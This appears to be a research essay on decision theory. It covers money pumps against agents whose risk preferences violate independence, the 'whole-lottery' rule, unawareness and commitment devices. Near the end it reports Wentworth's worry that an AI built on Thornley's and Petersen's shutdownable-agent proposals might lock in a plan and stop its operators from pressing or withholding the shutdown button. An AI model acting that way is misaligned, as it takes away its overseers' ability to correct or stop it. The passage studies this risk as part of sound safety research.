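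An expected-utility agent whose utility rises with money avoids the sure loss without any foresight. It pays for the first swap only if it values B minus $5 more than $30, because it also gives up $5 on tails. It pays for the second only if it values $24 at least as much as B minus $5. Making both swaps would require it to value $24 more than $30, so it refuses one of them. Which one it refuses depends on how cautious it is. With Forethought's exponential utility function and α = 0.01, the agent pays the $5 and then keeps B. With α = 0.02, it keeps A from the start.

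The agent with p² could protect itself by refusing to pay the $5 if it thought that an offer to swap back had more than about a 27% chance of arriving after heads. But it would then miss the better lottery whenever nobody was planning a second offer.

### Whether a surprise counts

By Gustafsson's definition this is not a money pump, because the agent did not know the whole problem in advance. That restriction is fair if the question is which preferences are rational. But an agent in the world loses the same $6 whether or not the case counts as a money pump, and it rarely knows in advance all the offers it will get.

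Some surprises hurt every agent. Even an expected-utility agent can be sold a worthless B by someone who has already seen the second coin land. In the example above, the exploiter knew no more about the coins than the agent did, but he knew what he was going to offer next. That was enough to take a sure profit from this agent, though not from an expected-utility agent. So a builder has reason to count losses from unforeseen offers against preferences that violate independence, even if a philosopher doesn't.

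Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, defends people who dislike unknown odds against the charge that they break their own plans. He argues that dynamic consistency concerns only the contingencies that a decision-maker envisages and plans for. The same argument is a good defense of the agent with the two coins. Its plan did not cover the offer to buy B, so it broke no plan by selling, but it still lost $6.

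### Four ways to answer the offer

Deciding afresh is one way to answer the unexpected offer, and it produces the loss. Here are three others:

- The agent can keep the local utility function of the plan it was following and judge the new offer by it.
- It can put a rigid lock on B, which refuses every swap.
- It can follow the whole-lottery rule, which means judging the new offer together with the branches that chance has already ruled out. After heads, the agent still counts the $95 that tails would have left it.

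A good response should also handle new information. Suppose the agent learns, after the first coin lands heads, that the second coin is loaded, so that B pays $100 only one time in ten. The table gives the agent's valuations of keeping B and of swapping to A, in that order, with both fees included.

| Response | Fair second coin | Loaded second coin |
|---|---|---|
| Decide afresh | 20 against 24: swaps | −4 against 24: swaps |
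| Old local utility function | 75 against 43.50: keeps B | 15 against 43.50: swaps |
| Rigid lock on B | keeps B | keeps B |
| Whole-lottery rule | 51.25 against 41.75: keeps B | 25.25 against 41.75: swaps |

The rigid lock blocks the exploiter but fails when the coin is loaded, because B-or-C, valued from the start and before fees, is then worth only 30.25, against 47.50 for A-or-C. The agents that swap in the right-hand column also end up $6 down, but a risk-neutral agent would do the same, because B less $5 now averages only $5. They lost money because they had paid for a gamble that turned out worse than they had reason to expect. With the whole-lottery rule, the agent swaps once B's chance of winning falls below about 37%. An agent that decides afresh swaps below about 54%, so the exploiter can profit from it with a fair coin.

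The old local utility function gives the right answer in both columns, but it has two drawbacks. First, it is flat above $95, the most the original plan could pay, so if both coins landed heads, the agent would refuse to exchange its $95 for a coin flip between $94 and $1 million. Second, using it amounts to rewriting the agent's risk preferences. As long as the agent judges new offers by this function, it is an expected-utility maximizer, risk-neutral between −$5 and $95. An agent that never knows when its decision tree has ended would stay that way permanently.

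### A proof with a gap

The whole-lottery rule seems to guarantee that the agent avoids sure losses. The agent keeps a record of what it would end up with, for every way the coins could fall, if it accepted no more trades. When chance rules out a branch, that branch's entry stays in the record unchanged. The agent accepts a trade only if the trade raises the REU of the whole record.

1. Every accepted trade raises this value, so the last record is worth more than the first.
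2. REU respects dominance, so a record with a lower payoff in every case has a lower value.
3. So the last record cannot be lower than the first in every case.

In the example, the first swap raises the value from 47.50 to 51.25. The second would lower it to 41.75, so the agent refuses.

The proof is correct about the record, but the record matches what the agent would get only if it would have made no trades on the branches that chance ruled out. An exploiter can violate that condition by preparing a surprise trade offer for each outcome of the first coin toss. Suppose the agent starts with B on heads and A on tails.

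| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | B | A |
| The exploiter pays 50 cents to exchange the two sides | A plus $0.50 | B plus $0.50 |
| After the coin lands, he offers the other option for $1 | B less $0.50 | A less $0.50 |

The agent values the starting lottery at 21.25 and the exchanged one at 21.75, so it takes the 50 cents. If the coin lands heads and it swaps A for B, its record would show B for both heads and tails, which is worth 24.88. If the coin lands tails and it swaps B for A, its record would show A for both, which is worth 29.75. It pays the dollar in either case, so it ends up 50 cents below where it started, however both coins fall.

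This happens because an agent with this r dislikes having a sure sum on one side of the coin and a gamble on the other, so it changes whichever side it finds itself on to match the other. On heads it assumes it would have kept B on tails, and on tails it assumes it would have kept A on heads. Both assumptions are false. An expected-utility agent never makes both swaps, since it would have to rank B above A on heads and A above B on tails.

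Keeping a fixed local utility function closes this gap. If the agent derives the function from its record just before the first coin lands and uses it for any surprise that follows, it refuses the swap on heads, where the A it holds is worth 45 and B is worth 38.75. It accepts the swap on tails, where the B it holds is worth 40 and A is worth 43.50. It ends up with A on both sides, at a value of 29.75. This works in general for a convex r, because gains in expected local utility on separate branches add up, and REU rises by at least their sum.

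The fixed function keeps the agent safe even if surprises come on every branch, but the agent can turn down a fortune that lies outside the range it planned for. Under the whole-lottery rule, the agent takes the fortune, but it is safe only if surprises come after just one outcome of each coin flip.

### What the record must contain

An agent that follows Machina's view that past risks still count must store the distribution of what the lost branches would have paid, though not its whole history. It must also be able to trust that distribution. After heads, the agent refuses to sell B only if tails would have left it at least $57, so anyone who can edit the stored tails payoff can change what the agent does now.

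The starting date of the record affects the answer, as in the earlier example where the two-coin tree is one side of a fair coin whose other side pays $30. An agent that starts its record before that coin values A-or-C at 34.38 and B-or-C less $5 at 30.94, so it never pays the $5. An agent that starts its record after that coin pays the $5 and then refuses to swap back. Either date is safe, but the loss returns if the agent changes the date between the two offers. If it paid the $5 using the later date and then switched to the earlier one, it would value keeping B at 30.94 and swapping to A at 31.44, so it would pay the extra dollar to swap. Deciding afresh is the extreme case, in which the agent starts a new record after every coin.

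News about odds causes a different problem. The agent should use anything it learns about the second coin. But suppose it learns, after the first coin has landed heads, that the first coin was loaded towards heads. An expected-utility agent would ignore this, because the coin has already landed. Under the whole-lottery rule, the news changes how much weight tails gets in the record. If the chance of heads was above about 91%, the agent prefers to swap B for A after all, and it ends up $6 down on heads and $5 down on tails. An exploiter can cause this loss by persuading the agent of something about the past, without changing anything about the future.

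If the agent refused to revise the odds of anything already settled, the proof would hold again, but the agent would be acting on odds it knows to be wrong. Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyse the same choice in *Open-minded updatelessness*, for agents that commit to a policy and later think of something new. In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy. If she is committed to daring whatever happens, he swerves and she scores 0. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares and she scores −1.

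Alice then realizes that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare whatever she does, and that she would lose 10 in a crash with one of them. If she thinks the chance of meeting one is more than one in ten, she would have done better to adopt the policy of swerving when the predictor dares. But a normal predictor can exploit this by daring so that she thinks of the crazy type and swerves. Macé and colleagues call Alice closed-minded if she ignores the new possibility and open-minded if she goes back and asks which policy she should have chosen. They show that no approach can always both choose the best policy by her current lights and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer choosing the best policy, even though it means sometimes being exploited.

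### Possibilities that had no probability

Alice had never thought of the crazy predictor, so she had not assigned it any probability, not even a small one. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness, and it is awkward for any agent that judges its choices from the perspective it had at the start.

Suppose the agent learns after heads that the machine tossing the first coin can jam, in which case the agent gets $30 and the game ends. Since the machine did not jam, an expected-utility agent can ignore that possibility. The whole-lottery agent has to add it to its record and estimate how likely it was. If it gives jamming more than about a 40% chance, it swaps B for A, and otherwise it keeps B.

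The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a partial answer called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of something new, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew, so heads and tails would stay equally likely here. But as Macé and colleagues point out, the rule does not settle what probability to give the new possibility, which the agent needs to know. They also report an objection from the philosophers Anna Mahtani and, separately, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson that discovering a possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Finding out that the machine jams might be a reason to suspect that it also favours heads.

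In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew applies the standard arguments for how to respond to new evidence to the case of new possibilities. The arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support several different rules for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to new possibilities much less than the response to new evidence. For most agents this complicates forming beliefs about the future, and for a whole-lottery agent it also affects choices that depend on what might have happened but didn't.

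An agent can know that its list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is the best way to understand a life-changing decision, in which a person expects to become aware of things they cannot yet describe. The person can still decide how many options to leave open.

### Updating that depends on the plan

Instead of keeping a record, the agent could change its attitude to risk after heads in whatever way makes its plan come out best. Economists have studied this mainly for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds. *Evolution and Ambiguity* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2021) notes that updating ambiguous beliefs generally breaks either dynamic consistency or separability, which leads some people to suspect that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. The paper adds that disagreement about which property to give up has made models of ambiguity aversion hard to apply to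 decisions over time.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up separability. They let an agent's updating depend on the plan it chose and the options it had at the outset, so that it never wants to abandon the plan. An agent with r(p) = p² could likewise keep to its plan after heads by adopting any risk attitude that ranks B above A.

Many attitudes uphold the plan to take B over A, but they differ on offers outside the original tree. Suppose someone unexpectedly offers the agent $45 for B. Under the whole-lottery rule, the agent sells, because it would accept any sure sum above $41.67. Under the old local utility function, it refuses, because it values B at $50. Both attitudes uphold the plan, so the plan alone doesn't determine whether the agent should sell.

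### A general rule as a commitment

An agent that foresees a decision tree can commit to a specific action in it, such as "take B on heads". To cover trees it did not foresee, it must commit to a rule that it can apply to any tree it faces. The best-developed rule of this kind is for agents with incomplete preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) builds on Thornley's idea that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent looks at the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks one that no other such plan strictly beat at an earlier point. Because the rule only chooses between acceptable plans, it never requires the agent to act against a preference. Petersen proves that an agent that follows it avoids sure losses and doesn't pass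 up sure gains, with or without chance events in the tree.

A "global" version covers trees that grow as the agent discovers new choices. The agent never picks something if it now knows that it could have had something better earlier. Petersen also asks whether a long run of surprises would gradually force such an agent to rank all outcomes. Surprises that bring only new choices between known outcomes never would. If surprises bring new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are separate groups of comparable outcomes. The count of groups assumes that preference and comparability are transitive.

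Three things would have to change for an agent that violates independence:

- After heads, the agent with the two coins strictly prefers A, so only A is acceptable and Petersen's rule has no tie to break. A rule that leads to B has to replace this comparison.
- The better thing that the agent could have had before is a whole lottery, such as B-or-C, so after a coin has landed the rule could forbid every remaining option, as Thornley's policy did. It has to compare records with records.
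- Petersen's results on unforeseen trees leave out chance events, which he postpones to later work. He suspects that they would not change his main conclusions, and for incomplete preferences he may be right. But violations of independence do harm only when there are chance events, and the exploiter who prepares a surprise for both sides of the coin shows that the extension is not routine.

The whole-lottery rule makes the first two changes, but that exploiter defeats it. A fixed local utility function makes all three changes, but the agent then maximizes expected utility until the tree is finished.

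The researcher John Wentworth objects that an agent with Petersen's rule is not much different from one with complete preferences. He argues that it picks a plan at the outset and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters because Petersen wants to support a proposal by Thornley for AI systems that let people shut them down. Wentworth fears that such a system would settle on a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome.

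The same is true of the two-coin agent, since it also acts like an expected-utility maximizer within one foreseen tree. That is less of a problem for an agent that only wants to keep its caution for the next tree, but the next tree has to be separate. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Petersen among others in arguing that rational agency does not require expected-utility maximization. They suggest that designers can build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. However, a surprise offer can connect two tasks that the designer treated as separate, and then coherence within each task is not enough.

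### Commitment against flexibility

An agent that locks itself into B does well unless the second coin turns out to be loaded. Keeping A available lets it respond to a loaded coin, but also lets it give in to temptation. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out how much choice to leave open in a model of saving.

A person divides a sum between spending now and saving for later. When the time comes, she will learn how badly she needs the money now, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. Beforehand, she can remove some of her options. She should remove all but the best if she expects no news about her need, and keep them all if she expects no temptation. If she expects both, the best set of options always includes a minimum level of savings. Above some level of need, she makes the same choice however great her need is. When her need is close to the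 greatest possible, temptation would lead her to spend more than her earlier self thinks right for even the greatest need, so her earlier self gains nothing by leaving her a choice there.

With only two possible levels of need, her best plan depends on how strong the temptation is compared with the difference between them. If temptation is weak, she can keep both of her ideal choices. If it is stronger, she can still choose differently in the two cases, but she must allow herself more spending than she would like. If it is stronger still, she does best to fix one choice for both.

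Amador and colleagues add that commitment and flexibility no longer conflict if someone else can observe and verify the need, because a contract can then depend on it. Code may be able to do this checking for the agent with the two coins. If the program can test the second coin, it can run a lock that takes B when the coin is fair and A when it is loaded.

If the program can't test the coin, it has to rely on the agent's report, and after heads the agent would report that the coin was loaded, even if it were fair, to get A. A forfeit of just over $5 for taking A solves this problem. If the coin is fair, the forfeit is enough to make the agent stick to B, as before. If the coin is loaded, the agent values A at $29 more than B, so it pays the forfeit and takes A. The table gives the agent's valuation at the start, when it knows only the probability that the second coin will turn out loaded.

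| Chance of a loaded coin | No lock | Rigid lock on B | A for a forfeit | Lock that tests the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.50 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 10% | 47.50 | 53.29 | 54.44 | 54.81 |
| 30% | 47.50 | 47.61 | 51.19 | 52.31 |
| 50% | 47.50 | 42.25 | 48.44 | 50.31 |

The rigid lock is better than no lock as long as the chance of a loaded coin is below about 30%. With the forfeit, the agent does at most $2 worse in the table than with the lock that tests the coin. The forfeit is an example of what Amador and colleagues call burning money. In their model, a saver with only two levels of need never has to burn money, because she can adjust how much she spends and saves. The agent with the two coins can't take a bit more of A and a bit less of B. When the saver has three levels of need, burning money can be worthwhile if the middle one is rare.

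A lock that tests the coin fails if the exploiter can forge the test result, because he can then make a fair coin look loaded and sell A back to the agent for its extra dollar. The forfeit avoids this as long as the agent itself isn't fooled.

These calculations also assume that the agent knows what might go wrong and how likely it is. Halac and Yared, who extend the model to governments that are tempted to overspend, observe that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, so that some discretion may be best. Surprises in the strict sense have no probabilities to put in the table, and the agent needs a limit that does not depend on them. For the agent with the two coins, the nearest thing to a minimum level of savings is a minimum price. If B pays $100 with probability p, the whole-lottery rule tells the agent after heads to sell B for no less than

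(100/3) × (2p + p²) dollars

This is $41.67 for a fair coin and $7 for the loaded coin. The exploiter's offer to take B and $1 in exchange for A amounts to $29 for B, so the agent refuses it if the coin is fair and accepts it if the coin is loaded. The formula fits in one line of code and handles any offer of sure money for B, from anyone at any time. If someone offers another gamble for B, the agent must consult its record.
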